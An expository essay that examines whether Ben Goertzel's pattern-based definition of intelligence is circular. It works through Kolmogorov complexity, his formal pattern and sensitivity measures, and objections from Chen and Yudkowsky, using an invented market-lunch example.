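# Is it circular to define intelligence as the ability to optimise complex functions?

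## What does it mean to define intelligence as optimising complex functions?

Ben Goertzel, a mathematician turned AI researcher, defined intelligence in *Chaotic Logic* (1994) as the ability to optimise complex functions of complex environments. By "complex" he means something close to "rich in patterns", which raises the question of whether the definition is circular.

Many researchers have defined intelligence by success at goals rather than by a list of faculties such as memory and reasoning. Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists about seventy definitions, including Goertzel's later "Achieving complex goals in complex environments". Marvin Minsky's is "the ability to solve hard problems", which leaves open for whom the problems are hard. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum include the observer in their definition, calling intelligence the power to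 quickly find an adequate solution in what looks to observers like an immense search space. In *Structure of Intelligence* (1993), Goertzel set a stricter standard, aiming for a mathematical definition that was "objective", meaning that it referred to no particular culture or species. That aim is harder to meet if complexity depends on the observer.

In 1994, Goertzel defined intelligence only briefly, to explain the word "intelligent" in his definition of a mind as the structure of an intelligent system. He calls an environment complex if it is unpredictable in its details but "somewhat structurally predictable", and a function complex if the same is true of its graph. Something is structurally predictable if a person who knows the patterns in its past can roughly predict the patterns in its future. For example, nobody can give the noon temperature on a date three months ahead, but anybody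 can say that July will be warmer than January in the northern hemisphere. Goertzel doesn't quantify "somewhat". A less loaded name for such a function is *pattern-rich*, meaning that it is hard to predict in detail but has regularities that help in predicting and optimising it.

### The effectiveness function

The function in the definition measures how well an action serves a goal. Goertzel's examples of goals are finding a mate, getting something to eat, building a transistor and browsing through a library. In each case, a person can choose among many possible sets of actions. If X is one of these sets and E is the environment, the effectiveness function f(X,E) gives the degree to which X achieves the goal in E. The person wants the X that makes f as large as possible.

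Suppose someone new to a town can walk to the market for lunch or go to the café next door. Lunch is worth 9 points to her if she gets it from the market and 5 if she gets it from the café. If she walks to the market and finds it shut, she goes hungry and scores 0. X is her choice for the day, E is whether the market is open, and f is her score.

She doesn't know E, and as Goertzel points out, nobody ever has complete information about the environment, present or future. So she has to estimate E and then find the best X given that estimate. Suppose the market opens only on Wednesdays and Saturdays, and bad weather keeps the traders at home on one in five of those days. If she never notices the timetable, her best choice is the café every day, and she averages 5 points. If she notices it, she goes to the market on those two days, where she can expect 7.2 points, and her average over the week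 rises to about 5.6. Somebody who also knew in advance which market days the traders would skip could average about 5.9.

The gap between 5 and 5.6 is the value of the pattern to her, and the gap between 5.6 and 5.9 is the detail that the pattern leaves out. Goertzel gives this kind of argument for putting pattern recognition at the centre of intelligence. In a complex environment, one cannot predict the next state well even with a good knowledge of recent states, but one can predict the coming structure from the past structure. An intelligent system therefore has to recognise patterns in the past, store them, and model the future by assuming that some of them will continue.

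### Why the function has to be complex

Without the word "complex", the definition would count far too many things as intelligent. Suppose one kitchen supplies every stall and café in a town with the same dish, always in stock, so that f(X,E) is 5 whatever X and E are. Every choice is then optimal. The new arrival optimises this function perfectly, but so does a person who picks a door by rolling dice, and so would a stone, if staying put counts as an action. Goertzel wrote in *Structure of Intelligence* (1993) that if all actions are equally appropriate in all situations, intelligence becomes "a moot point". His formal definition in that book therefore gives more credit for functions that take more computation to optimise.

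A function can also be too easy to optimise without being constant. If the market opens every day, the choice between the market and the café matters, but a visitor learns all there is to learn in a day or two.

Goertzel's definition needs a requirement on the function as well as a complex environment. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a rival formal definition, describes an environment with many complex relations between what an agent does and what it observes, but where the reward is always maximal, whatever the agent does. However complex this environment is, an agent that does nothing is optimal in it, because the structure is irrelevant to the goal. Goertzel's two requirements therefore have to be connected, so that the regularities in the environment make a difference to f.

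The functions should not be as unpredictable as possible, because pure randomness leaves little to learn. Suppose the traders toss a fair coin every morning to decide whether to open. The market is then worth 4.5 points on average and the café is still worth 5, so the best policy is to eat at the café every day. A visitor who records every toss for years will do no better than one who ignores them. Knowing the tosses in advance would raise the average to 7, but studying past tosses cannot provide that knowledge. *Universal Intelligence* describes a similar game, in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one. A player can find out whether the coins are biased and adjust the guess, but once the odds are known there is nothing more to learn.

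This is why it matters that Goertzel changed "unpredictable" to "complex" between his two books. The synopsis in *Structure of Intelligence* refers to complex functions of *unpredictable* environments, and the coin-tossing traders are certainly unpredictable. I suspect nobody would want a definition that makes coping with them the height of intelligence. Goertzel plainly didn't, since the same book argues that a mind has no chance of predicting anything if past patterns don't help predict future ones. "Complex", as he explains it in 1994, includes the requirement that past patterns do help.

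### Measuring complexity by program length

The usual starting point for measuring how much regularity an environment contains is the length of computer programs. We can write the market's history as a string of bits, with 1 for each day it opened and 0 for each day it stayed shut. A thousand weeks give 7,000 bits. The table shows the first two weeks of such a record for three markets, with the rough length of a short Python program that prints the whole record. That length counts eight bits for each typed character and one bit for each day that the program has to store outright.

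| Market | First two weeks | Approximate program length |
|---|---|---|
| Always open | 1111111 1111111 | 120 bits |
| Wednesdays and Saturdays, weather permitting | 0010010 0010000 | 2,500 bits |
| Coin toss every morning | 1001110 0101101 | 7,300 bits |

For the first market, the fifteen-character program `print("1"*7000)` prints the whole record. For the second, the program contains the weekly rule and a list of what happened on the 2,000 market days. A better encoding could use the four-in-five odds to shorten the list to about 1,450 bits, but the instructions for unpacking it would be longer. For the third, the program has to contain the record itself.

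The length of the *shortest* program that outputs a string x is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, one of three people who arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. In symbols,

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x },

where p is a program, l(p) is its length in bits, and U is the machine that runs it. U has to be a universal machine, meaning one that can imitate any other computer when it receives a suitable program. Any general-purpose programming language will serve, given unlimited memory. The particular machine on which one measures the lengths is the *reference machine*.

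That K depends on a reference machine looks like a serious defect, since a string might have a short program in Python and only a long one in Java. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal machines there is a constant C such that

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

for every string x. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, prove it with a compiler. Take the shortest Java program for x, and put in front of it a LISP program that translates Java into LISP. The result is a LISP program for x, longer than the Java one by the length of the translator, and the translator is the same whatever x is. The same argument works in the other direction. For very long strings a fixed constant hardly matters. For short ones it can be larger than the differences one is trying to measure, and Grünwald and Vitányi warn that the value of K for a single string is not very meaningful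 on its own. The figures in the table are figures for Python.

### Why the longest program is not the richest pattern

The coin-toss record has the longest program of the three, and a counting argument shows why we should expect this. There are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so there aren't enough short programs for every string to have one. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of 7,000 bits have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. The rest are close to incompressible, and a fair coin will almost certainly produce one of them.

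If "complex" meant "high in Kolmogorov complexity", the most complex environment would be the one where the diary is useless. In *Chaotic Logic*, Goertzel credits this objection to Charles Bennett, who complained in 1982 that program length measures randomness rather than structure. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann made a similar criticism and proposed "effective complexity", which is meant to count only the non-random part of a string's description. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) proves that incompressible strings score low on that measure, as they should.

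The distinction has practical uses too. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to measure what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. They compare pictures of animals with the same pictures after their pixels have been shuffled. A model can learn features from the originals that help it with other tasks. The shuffled pictures are highly unpredictable, but a model learns next to nothing from them.

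Goertzel wants to count patterns, and he informally defines a pattern as "a representation as something simpler". He gives the example of a computer screen of about twenty thousand pixels. If the screen shows four horizontal stripes, one can list the colour of every pixel or tell the computer to fill each quarter of the screen with black or white. The second description is far shorter and yields the same picture, so it is a pattern in the picture. A screen full of static has no such short description. One can quickly generate other static that looks much the same, but that does not describe this particular screen.

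The weekly timetable is a pattern in the second market's record in this sense. The timetable and the list of what happened on market days take about 2,500 bits together, and they reproduce the record's 7,000 bits. The timetable alone reproduces the record approximately. The always-open market also has a pattern, which is very strong but has little variety. Goertzel's measure of complexity adds up all the different patterns in a thing without counting their overlaps twice. It is lowest for a random string, very small for a string of zeros, and higher for things with many different patterns, which are neither random nor uniform.

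### Patterns and their finders

The pattern is easy to see in the stripes and the timetable, but harder to see in the binary digits of π. Most people would take the first 7,000 digits for a record of coin tosses, and a compressor such as gzip, which looks for repeated stretches, could not shorten them. Yet a fixed program can compute them, given a few extra bits that specify where to stop. If the traders opened their market according to the digits of π, a visitor who noticed this could predict every opening and eat as well as possible for the rest of her life, while everyone else in town would think the traders were tossing a coin.

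There is also no general procedure for settling such cases because, as Grünwald and Vitányi explain, no program can compute K(x) for every string. Finding a shorter program for x gives a lower upper bound on K(x), but in general one cannot tell whether a still shorter one exists. Failure to find a pattern is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Limits on computing time make the gap wider. Finzi and colleagues give the example of a strong pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret key into a long string. The string has a short description, which consists of the generator and the key, but an observer without the key could not tell it from coin tosses in any feasible amount of time. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist.

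Goertzel first introduces complexity as though it were an objective quantity. He adds in *Chaotic Logic* that a pattern can also be defined relative to an observer, as a process that produces a thing and appears simpler than the thing to that observer. Under this definition, the meaning of "complex" depends partly on an observer, and the word appears twice in the definition of intelligence.

The definition may be circular. The complexity of a function or an environment is measured by the patterns in it, and something has to find those patterns. Finding them seems to require intelligence, which is what the definition was supposed to explain.

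## How do the pattern-based definitions work in detail?

Goertzel's formal version of the definition, in chapters 3 and 4 of *Structure of Intelligence*, uses a fixed set of patterns, C, in place of an observer. Only regularities that belong to C count towards the structure of an environment. We can use *assessor* to mean whatever determines how much pattern a thing contains, whether that is a person, a program or a fixed set like C. Using a set as the assessor may not avoid the circularity, because somebody has to choose the set. The formal version also leaves several other choices open.

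### When a description counts as a pattern

Chapter 3 of *Structure of Intelligence* starts with an operation that combines y and z into a new thing, written y∗z, and a number |x| for the complexity of each thing x. In the main case, y is a program, z is the data it runs on, y∗z is the output, and complexity is length. Two conditions make the pair (y,z) a pattern in x. Combining y with z must give exactly x, and the total cost must be lower than the complexity of x:

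a|y| + b|z| + cC(y,z) < |x|.

C(y,z) is the effort of getting x out of y and z, for example the number of steps the program takes. (It has nothing to do with the set C; Goertzel uses the letter twice.) The constants a, b and c are weights. They can all be 1, and setting c to 0 ignores running time. A pattern in x is therefore a way of producing x that costs less than x itself. Its *intensity* is the fraction of the cost that it saves:

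IN[(y,z)|x] = (|x| − [a|y| + b|z| + cC(y,z)]) / |x|.

This number is positive if the pair is a pattern, and it can't exceed 1.

Goertzel works through the inequality for the string 1000110001100011000110001, which is 10001 repeated five times. He uses a limited machine that can only substitute one string for another. The instruction "(10001,1,z)" makes the machine replace each 1 in z with 10001, and is 11 characters long. The data z is 11111, which is 5 characters long. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the total is 16, compared with the string's 25, so this is a pattern with intensity (25 − 16)/25 = 0.36. If running time also counts, with c = 1 and one step for each of the five substitutions, the total is 21 and the intensity falls to 0.16. On a machine that needed nine or more steps, it would not be a pattern.

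The same formula applies to the 7,000-bit records of the three markets. If we ignore running time, the program for the always-open market has an intensity of 0.98, and the program for the Wednesday and Saturday market has an intensity of 0.64. The program for the coin-toss market has an intensity of −0.04, so it is not a pattern in the record.

Complexity can be measured by something other than length. In another of Goertzel's examples, A is a one-inch square picture, B is a five-inch square made of twenty-five copies of A, and the complexity of a picture is the amount of black in it. The instruction for laying out the copies is about 37 symbols long and uses 24 joining operations, which makes 61. The repetition is therefore a pattern in B only if B contains over 61 units more black than A does. Goertzel remarks that this depends on the units of measurement. If A is half black, the difference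 is 12 square inches, or about 7,700 square millimetres, so the repetition counts as a pattern when area is measured in square millimetres but not in square inches. Measuring everything in bits avoids this problem, but one must still choose a measure of complexity before applying the definition.

### Patterns that are only roughly right

Most useful patterns don't reproduce a thing exactly. The timetable of the second market leaves out the weather, for instance. Goertzel therefore defines an *approximate* pattern, for which he needs a distance d between things. The condition becomes

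[1 + d(x, y∗z)] × [a|y| + b|z| + cC(y,z)] < |x|,

so that a less accurate description has to be shorter to qualify. He assumes that a meaningful distance exists and doesn't say which to use.

The choice can matter a great deal. The program `print("0010010"*1000)` prints the timetable alone. It is 168 bits long, and it is wrong about the 400 market days when the traders stayed at home. Here are three ways to measure the distance, again ignoring running time:

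| Distance d | Timetable program, in the timetable market's record | Program that prints only 1s, in the coin-toss record |
|---|---|---|
| Number of wrong days | Not a pattern | Not a pattern |
| Fraction of wrong days | Intensity 0.97 | Intensity 0.97 |
| One unit per fifty wrong days | Intensity 0.78 | Not a pattern |

The first distance is so strict that the timetable doesn't count as a pattern. The second is so lenient that a record of coin tosses contains an intense pattern, "always open", which is wrong half the time. The third gives the sensible answer in both cases, but I chose the number fifty to get those answers.

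### The structure of an object

Goertzel defines the *structure* of x, written St(x), as the set of all approximate patterns in x. One of his examples is a string of 95 digits in which the block 100100100100100100 occurs four times, with other digits in between. Replacing each block with a single letter gives a description of 51 characters, while replacing each 100 with a letter gives one of 56 characters. The structure of the string includes both patterns, which have intensities of 0.46 and 0.41 respectively.

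The two patterns also overlap, since the block is itself 100 repeated six times. Goertzel's measure of complexity, which he calls *structural complexity*, avoids counting this kind of overlap twice. The substitution machine can't combine the two patterns into one description of the string ("repeat a block, which is itself a repetition of 100"), but an ordinary programming language can. So the patterns in a string depend on the machine used to express them.

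In *Chaotic Logic*, Goertzel simplified the condition to |y| + |z| < |x|. He also made the structure of x a fuzzy set, meaning that patterns can belong to it to different degrees. A pattern's degree of membership is its intensity.

The 1993 theory of intelligence uses one more quantity, the *structural distance* between two things, written d#(x,y). This is the total amount of pattern found in one but not the other. Two screens of static differ in about half their pixels, but their structural distance is zero because neither contains any pattern. Two photographs of the same street might differ in almost every pixel and still be structurally close.

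### Coupling a system to its environment

In Chapter 4 of *Structure of Intelligence*, Goertzel informally defines intelligence as "the ability to behave appropriately under unpredictable conditions", a definition he borrows from a 1975 book on robots by Winkless and Browning. He likes it because it explains why a chess program isn't very intelligent. The program behaves appropriately, but only in a world of a few pieces that move in fixed ways. He concedes that appropriateness is subjective and that unpredictability is relative. To a creature that could live in 77 dimensions, our world might look as predictable as chess looks to us. He then tries to make both terms mathematically precise.

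He models the system S and the environment E as two computers, each of which affects the other:

Sₜ = f(Sₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁)
Eₜ = g(Sₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁).

The states of S and E at time t each depend on both states a moment earlier, and possibly on chance. Here f is the rule that determines what happens next, not the effectiveness function from *Chaotic Logic*. If S is the woman looking for lunch and E is the town, then whether the market is open affects where she goes, and if she buys the last pie, the stall has none left. Since S can change E, the model covers shaping an environment as well as adapting to one.

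The two computers together form a dynamical system, meaning a set of states with a rule that takes each state to the next. Let f now stand for this rule. Applying f repeatedly to a state x gives a *trajectory* x, f(x), f²(x) and so on. Goertzel measures unpredictability with four *sensitivities*. A sensitivity is high when approximate knowledge of one thing is a poor guide to another.

| Sensitivity | What one knows approximately | What one tries to predict |
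|---|---|---|
| Liapunov | The starting state | A later state |
| Structural | The starting state | The patterns in the trajectory |
| Reverse structural | The patterns in the trajectory | The state it reaches |
| Structural-structural | The patterns in the past | The patterns in the future |

Liapunov sensitivity comes from chaos theory. To find it at a point x, take every starting point y within a distance a of x, run each for n steps, and average how far they end up from where x ends up. The other three are Goertzel's own. For structural sensitivity, the starting points are the same, but one compares the patterns in the trajectories instead of their final states:

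K(a,n) = the average, over all y with d(x,y) < a, of d#(x f(x) … fⁿ(x), y f(y) … fⁿ(y)).

Suppose that four other towns start out almost exactly like the first, and that only weekly timetables count as patterns. A thousand weeks later, three of the towns still hold markets on Wednesdays and Saturdays, though it rained on different days in each. In the fourth, the traders now toss a coin every morning to decide whether to hold a market. The first three records contain almost the same patterns as the original town's, so their structural distance from it is close to zero. The fourth record contains none of those patterns, so its distance is D, the total amount of pattern in the original record. The structural sensitivity at this starting point is therefore about D/4.

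That figure uses the arithmetic mean. Goertzel's definition of an average allows any value from the smallest to the largest, so one could also use the maximum, which gives D. He thinks the maximum gives too much weight to unlikely outcomes for guessing what will probably happen. Calculating the sensitivity of the whole system requires a second average, over the sensitivities at individual points, and he leaves the choice of that average open too.

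The three similar towns illustrate why Goertzel wanted new measures. Nobody could have predicted from their starting states whether it would rain on a given Wednesday fifteen years later, so they are highly sensitive in the Liapunov sense, but their timetables were predictable all along. Goertzel conjectures that societies, brains and ecosystems are highly sensitive in the first three senses but much less so in the structural-structural sense, so studying past patterns helps predict future ones. He thinks high intelligence is generally impossible in environments without that property.

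### Where the set C comes in

Structural distance, d#, refers to *all* the patterns in a thing. No program can compute it because, according to chapter 9 of *Structure of Intelligence*, no algorithm can find every pattern in an arbitrary object. Goertzel therefore replaces d# with a distance based only on the patterns in some computable set C. Each kind of sensitivity then becomes relative to C.

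Chapter 3 of *Structure of Intelligence* offers several candidates for C. The simplest contains only descriptions that store a repeated figure once and insert it where needed. A richer one allows repetitions within repetitions and is close to Lempel-Ziv compression. Goertzel also defines a series of sets using Boolean formulas (built from "and", "or" and "not") with at most n uses of "and" and "or". Raising n admits more patterns, and any given pattern is included once n is large enough. But no single computable set captures every kind of structure. He argues that the Boolean sets are relevant to minds because no brain can compute formulas of unlimited size.

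In chapter 4 of *Structure of Intelligence*, Goertzel stops mentioning C after the main definition for simplicity, but he insists that it is "essential in order that intelligence be possible". That seems right, given that he defines perception as pattern recognition. A finite mind can't recognise every pattern, so if its score depended on all of them, it would depend on regularities the mind couldn't use. He doesn't single out one C as correct.

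### Building up to Definition 4.5

To define the remaining term, "appropriately", Goertzel writes A(Sₜ, Eₜ₋₁) for the appropriateness of the system's state at time t, given the environment a moment earlier, and assumes that it is a real number. It might measure survival value, or the power that the system gains from an action. Behaving appropriately then means making A large. Goertzel considers the objection that a system may develop its own A over time, and replies that we would then have to ask what it means to develop an A intelligently. At some level, he says, one "inevitably arrives at a value judgement".

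Intelligence is now "the ability to maximize A under unpredictable conditions". To measure it for a given A, Goertzel combines three quantities:

- how accurately the system maximises A,
- the proportion of environments in which it does so,
- how sensitive those environments are.

An environment counts as sensitive to a given degree only if it is at least that sensitive no matter which system is coupled to it, so one clumsy system can't make an environment count as unpredictable.

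Goertzel's formula multiplies the three quantities, but this doesn't give a single number. Suppose that, at sensitivity 4, a system achieves 90% accuracy in half of the environments and 60% accuracy in all of them. The products are 1.8 and 2.4. A real system would have a range of such products, and Goertzel summarises them with "some measure of size", without picking one. He also doesn't explain how to weigh different environments against each other when working out the proportion.

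There is also the problem that any system maximises a constant A perfectly. Goertzel has a similar complaint about psychologists who define intelligence as adaptation to an environment, since the cockroach is probably better adapted to its environment than we are to ours. Definition 4.5 deals with this by adding a second factor. Relative to a computable set of patterns C, the structural intelligence of a system S is

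I(S) = max over all A of [I(S,A) × comp(A)],

where I(S,A) is the structural intelligence of S with respect to A, relative to C, and comp(A) is the computational complexity of optimising A. Liapunov intelligence and the other two kinds have the same form, with a different sensitivity in the first factor. A system's *general* intelligence, as the book uses the phrase, is the average of three of them, leaving out the structural-structural kind.

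Some invented numbers show what each factor is for:

| Function | I(S,A) | comp(A) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Timetable | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Very hard puzzle | 1 | 8 | 8 |

The first factor measures how well the system does, and the second prevents it from scoring highly on something trivial. The system's score is its highest product, which here is 12. A system that had mastered the timetable and could do nothing else would also score 12. The maximum is taken over *all* functions, including contrived ones that nobody would call goals.

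Patterns in the sense of chapter 3 affect only the first factor, through the sensitivities. The second factor concerns computing effort, whereas *Chaotic Logic* calls a function complex if its graph has patterns. A function can take a lot of computing to optimise without being rich in patterns. For example, opening a combination lock with a million settings takes a long search, because no regularity in the wrong settings helps anyone find the right one.

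Straight after the definition, Goertzel admits that there is "no apparent means of estimating the intelligence of any given entity" with it. Using C removes the problem of the uncomputable distance, but anyone calculating a score would still have to choose C, the distance for approximate patterns, the weights a, b and c, the averages, the measure of size, the weighting of environments and a way to count computing effort. An exact pattern in a string is precisely defined once the machine and the weights are fixed, and the sensitivities are precise given several further choices. The definition of intelligence built on them is more of a template, which yields a definite measure only when someone fills in the rest.

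### From functions to goals

Goertzel is now better known for a shorter definition of intelligence, as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. Its wording changed gradually. *From Complexity to Creativity* (Goertzel, 1997) defined intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in difficult-to-predict environments". Goertzel had replaced "functions" with "goals", though he still formalised a goal as a function from states of the environment to outcomes that can be at least partly ranked.

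He also sketched how to make both adjectives precise. An environment is difficult to predict if small differences in its state grow quickly, but patterns from before a given time correlate moderately with patterns from after it. A goal is complex if its value can change sharply with small changes in the environment, but patterns in one part of its graph correlate moderately with patterns in another. These definitions give a more mathematical form to the idea from *Chaotic Logic* of being unpredictable in detail but structurally predictable. But he gave no threshold for "moderate" and didn't say how to calculate the correlation between two sets of patterns.

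In a January 2002 mailing-list post titled *intelligence*, Goertzel (2002) preferred to define intelligence as "the ability to achieve a variety of complex goals in complex environments". He thought this definition would become rigorous when combined with a mathematical theory of complexity. He added that it would be hard to connect with an IQ test, because such theories rely on "slippery things like Universal Turing Machines".

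Two months later, Goertzel (2002), in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, gave the definition as "the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment" and attributed it to the 1993 book. That is a fair summary of the idea, but chapter 4 words it differently, describing a system that maximises A under unpredictable conditions. The two definitions also differ in substance. In the 2002 essay, a system is more intelligent the greater the *total* complexity of the goals it can achieve, other things being equal, whereas Definition 4.5 counts only the best single function. The system that had mastered one timetable would therefore match a more versatile system under the old definition but rank below it under the new one.

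Goertzel also wrote in the essay, nine years after *Structure of Intelligence*, that formalising the definitions would take "a number of arbitrary decisions". He wasn't sure how much this would add, since nobody had yet done any calculations or proofs with the formal versions.

Goertzel (2006), in *The Hidden Pattern*, kept the short formula and still measured complexity by the amount of pattern. He added that a system has a goal if it *acts as if* it were pursuing it, whether or not it represents the goal internally. The definition does not require using few resources, so a machine with an IQ of 500 that runs on 5,000 computers counts as more intelligent than one with an IQ of 100 that runs on a single computer, though the second has more of what Goertzel calls "efficient intelligence".

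Goertzel also increasingly acknowledged that the definition depends on a point of view. In 1993, he conceded that appropriateness is subjective. By 2006, he called his whole view of intelligence "subjective rather than objective", because it depends on someone judging which goals and environments are complex. If dolphins are bad at the goals that humans find complex, Goertzel says, they are unintelligent from our point of view, but we can't infer from this how intelligent they are from their own. He recommends using the definition mainly to compare similar systems with similar goals and environments. He thinks even an IQ test for machines could not be used to compare his own AI system with a human.

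An appendix to the same book concedes that the original theory of pattern suffers from "a certain mathematical sterility", since it had proved difficult to get interesting theorems or algorithms out of it. Goertzel's replacement uses probability. Roughly, F is a pattern in G if F is simpler than G and G is more likely when F is true than when it is false. The intensity is

IN(F,G) = [c(G) − c(F)]⁺ × [P(G|F) − P(G|not F)]⁺,

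where c measures complexity and the plus signs mean that negative values count as zero. If F is "today is Wednesday or Saturday" and G is "the market is open", the second bracket is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. One then multiplies by however much simpler F is than G.

Goertzel found some practical use for this probabilistic version in his AI project, and he later proposed another formal measure, pragmatic general intelligence, which builds on Legg and Hutter's work. But he says explicitly that the probabilistic version doesn't remove the subjectivity. One still has to assume a background process that supplies the probabilities, whereas the old theory required assuming a measure of simplicity before defining anything else.

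## Is the definition circular?

The complaint that Goertzel's definition is circular can mean at least three things. It can mean that nobody can explain what a pattern is without already knowing what intelligence is (*definitional circularity*). It can mean that the definition leads to a regress, because choosing a good assessor takes judgement and so seems to need another assessor. Or it can mean only that different assessors give different scores (*assessor-relativity*). Only definitional circularity would leave the definition without a meaning.

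### When a circle is vicious

Philosophers don't consider every circular definition faulty. Lloyd Humberstone's *Two Types of Circularity* (1997) distinguishes accounts that only use the concept they explain from accounts that nobody can apply without first knowing what the concept applies to. Suppose we define a fashionable café as one that most people in town believe is fashionable. Someone who had never heard the word "fashionable" would learn nothing from this definition, but a pollster could still use it to find out which cafés are fashionable without having an opinion of her own.

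In *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1993), Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap give a way to test circular definitions. One guesses which things the word applies to, uses the guess to apply the definition, and repeats with the result. If every starting guess eventually leads to the same verdict about a thing, the definition settles that case even though it is circular.

We can try this on a deliberately circular definition: a system is intelligent if it is good at finding the patterns that intelligent systems care about. Suppose there are two systems. One finds weekly timetables and cares about nothing else, and the other does the same with the digits of π. If we guess that only the timetable system is intelligent, then only timetables matter, and our guess fits the definition. Guessing that only the π system is intelligent fits equally well. The circle is vicious because we can't use the definition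 to tell which system is intelligent. Goertzel's definition would have the same fault if his assessor had to be intelligent in the sense he is defining.

### Does "pattern" depend on "intelligence"?

The formal version of the definition isn't circular. In *Structure of Intelligence*, Goertzel starts with a machine and a measure of complexity, uses them to define patterns, uses patterns to define sensitivity, and only then defines intelligence. The idea of a pattern also has uses unrelated to minds. In *Measuring Static Complexity*, Goertzel (1992) defined patterns using a universal machine and applied them to the complexity of binary sequences.

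One way to test for circularity is to use an assessor that nobody would call intelligent, such as the compressor gzip. If C contains only the kinds of pattern that gzip can find, Definition 4.5 still works, and calculating the scores doesn't require a view about intelligence. The scores might be poor, though, since a market that opened according to the digits of π would count as patternless.

The informal version in *Chaotic Logic* is more open to the charge of circularity, because it explains structural predictability through a person who knows the patterns in the past. The definition is circular if it specifies "an intelligent person", but not if it specifies a particular person or anything that runs a particular program.

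The definition would be circular only if the rule for choosing C referred to intelligence, as in "let C be the patterns that intelligent beings use". An intelligent being had to choose C, but that doesn't make the definition circular. People also chose the length of the metre, and we can still define length without mentioning people.

The definition also isn't circular just because some patterns take great intelligence to find. A best move in chess is one that leads to the best result a player can force against perfect play. The rules determine the best moves, and a weak player can understand the idea, though nobody can work out the answer for most positions. Similarly, once we fix a machine and a measure of complexity, a string contains certain patterns whether or not anybody is clever enough to find them.

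### Choosing the assessor

Somebody still has to decide which C to use. We would like it to contain the patterns that matter, but deciding which patterns matter seems to need another assessor, and yet another to check that one's choices. Picking the simplest assessor doesn't help, because we would then need a way to measure the simplicity of assessors. Simplicity causes similar trouble in science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science*, judgements about which theory is simpler often seem hopelessly subjective.

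The regress is not vicious, because an assessor can give a verdict before another assessor has approved it. To check that a ruler is accurate I need another ruler, but I can read a length off the first one without checking it. Likewise, gzip produces a file of a definite length whether or not anybody has shown that it is the right program to use.

The remaining question is which assessor is better. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, takes a method for such questions from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who studied how scientists replace vague everyday concepts with exact ones. Carnap thought we should judge a replacement against its rivals by its similarity to the everyday concept, its exactness, its usefulness for stating general laws, and its simplicity. He thought it made little sense to ask whether a replacement is correct. His example is the word "fish", which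 once covered whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept because it was more useful to them, though it matched ordinary speech less well.

On this approach, one C would be better than another if the resulting scores better predicted, say, how quickly systems learn new tasks. An experiment could test that without another judge of patterns. But Goertzel admitted he had no way to calculate anyone's score, so he couldn't have run such an experiment. Researchers would also have to choose what the scores should predict, and that choice depends on what they want the concept for.

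### When assessors disagree

In *Structure of Intelligence*, Goertzel describes a 1971 experiment in which Cole, Gay and Sharp asked Kpelle adults in West Africa to sort twenty familiar objects into groups that belonged together. Western adults tend to put knives with forks and spoons. The Kpelle, like Western children, sorted by use, so that a knife might go with an orange. When the researchers asked them to sort the objects as a stupid person would, they sorted them like Western adults.

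Both ways of sorting follow a real regularity in the objects. A Western examiner and a Kpelle examiner would reward different regularities, but each could give everybody a definite score without defining intelligence in terms of itself. This assessor-relativity is no more circular than saying that a passenger is moving relative to the road but not relative to the car.

Chen makes a related objection to defining intelligence as the ability to solve complex problems. He grants that the definition has some support from psychology, where a meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.43 between IQ tests and tests of complex problem solving. He also agrees that the problems have to be complex, because mice run mazes very quickly and some slime moulds find the shortest path through them, yet we don't conclude that they are more intelligent than people. But he thinks the word "complex" is the definition's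 most serious flaw, because what is complex for one person may not be for another, and the difference may be greater still between a person and a machine. He argues that no single definition can measure complexity precisely for everyone.

That is a good objection to the short formula "complex goals in complex environments", which doesn't specify how to measure complexity. It is weaker against the formal version, which becomes precise once somebody makes the choices it leaves open. The problem is that there are several exact measures of complexity, and they disagree.

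Chen has two other objections, neither of which is about circularity. The first is that as the systems being tested improve, examiners need harder problems, and eventually they will need ones whose answers they don't know. The second is that solving problems depends heavily on motor skills, whereas intelligence is mainly a mental ability. He imagines a man sitting inside a robot that gives him enormous strength, speed and precision. The man can solve more problems, but he hasn't become more intelligent. This counts against Goertzel's definition as well, because the robot can help someone raise the value of the function they are trying to optimise.

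### Is useful similarity an AI-complete problem?

A sharper version of the charge came up in April 2002 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was arguing with Goertzel about a draft of his own *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002).

On 13 April, in *RE: DGI Paper*, Goertzel (2002) challenged Yudkowsky's claim that the internet lacked a "tractable fitness landscape" for a young AI to learn from. A fitness landscape gives a value to each possible solution, and it is tractable if a learner can reach good solutions through a series of small improvements. Goertzel thought that online financial and biological data were quite tractable. An AI could begin by trading on the markets or discussing biological databases with biologists in a formal language, and move on to ordinary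 language later.

Goertzel also claimed that any black-box optimisation method, such as simulated evolution, has a kind of general intelligence but uses too many resources. (A black-box method tries solutions and sees how well they do, without any other knowledge of the problem.) Yudkowsky (2002), in *Patterns and intelligence*, replied that such methods were "generic" rather than "general", meaning that they can be applied to anything but usually solve only a small fraction of cases. He traced the disagreement to their different definitions of a pattern.

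One of Yudkowsky's objections was to Goertzel's reliance on similarity. Approximate patterns need a measure of similarity, as Goertzel had acknowledged in his essay the month before, when he asked how approximate "approximate" is. Yudkowsky saw no good way to define similarity that would be useful for intelligence. He thought that judging whether one thing is a *useful* approximation of another is "ultimately an AI-complete problem", meaning that solving it in general would be as hard as building a full AI.

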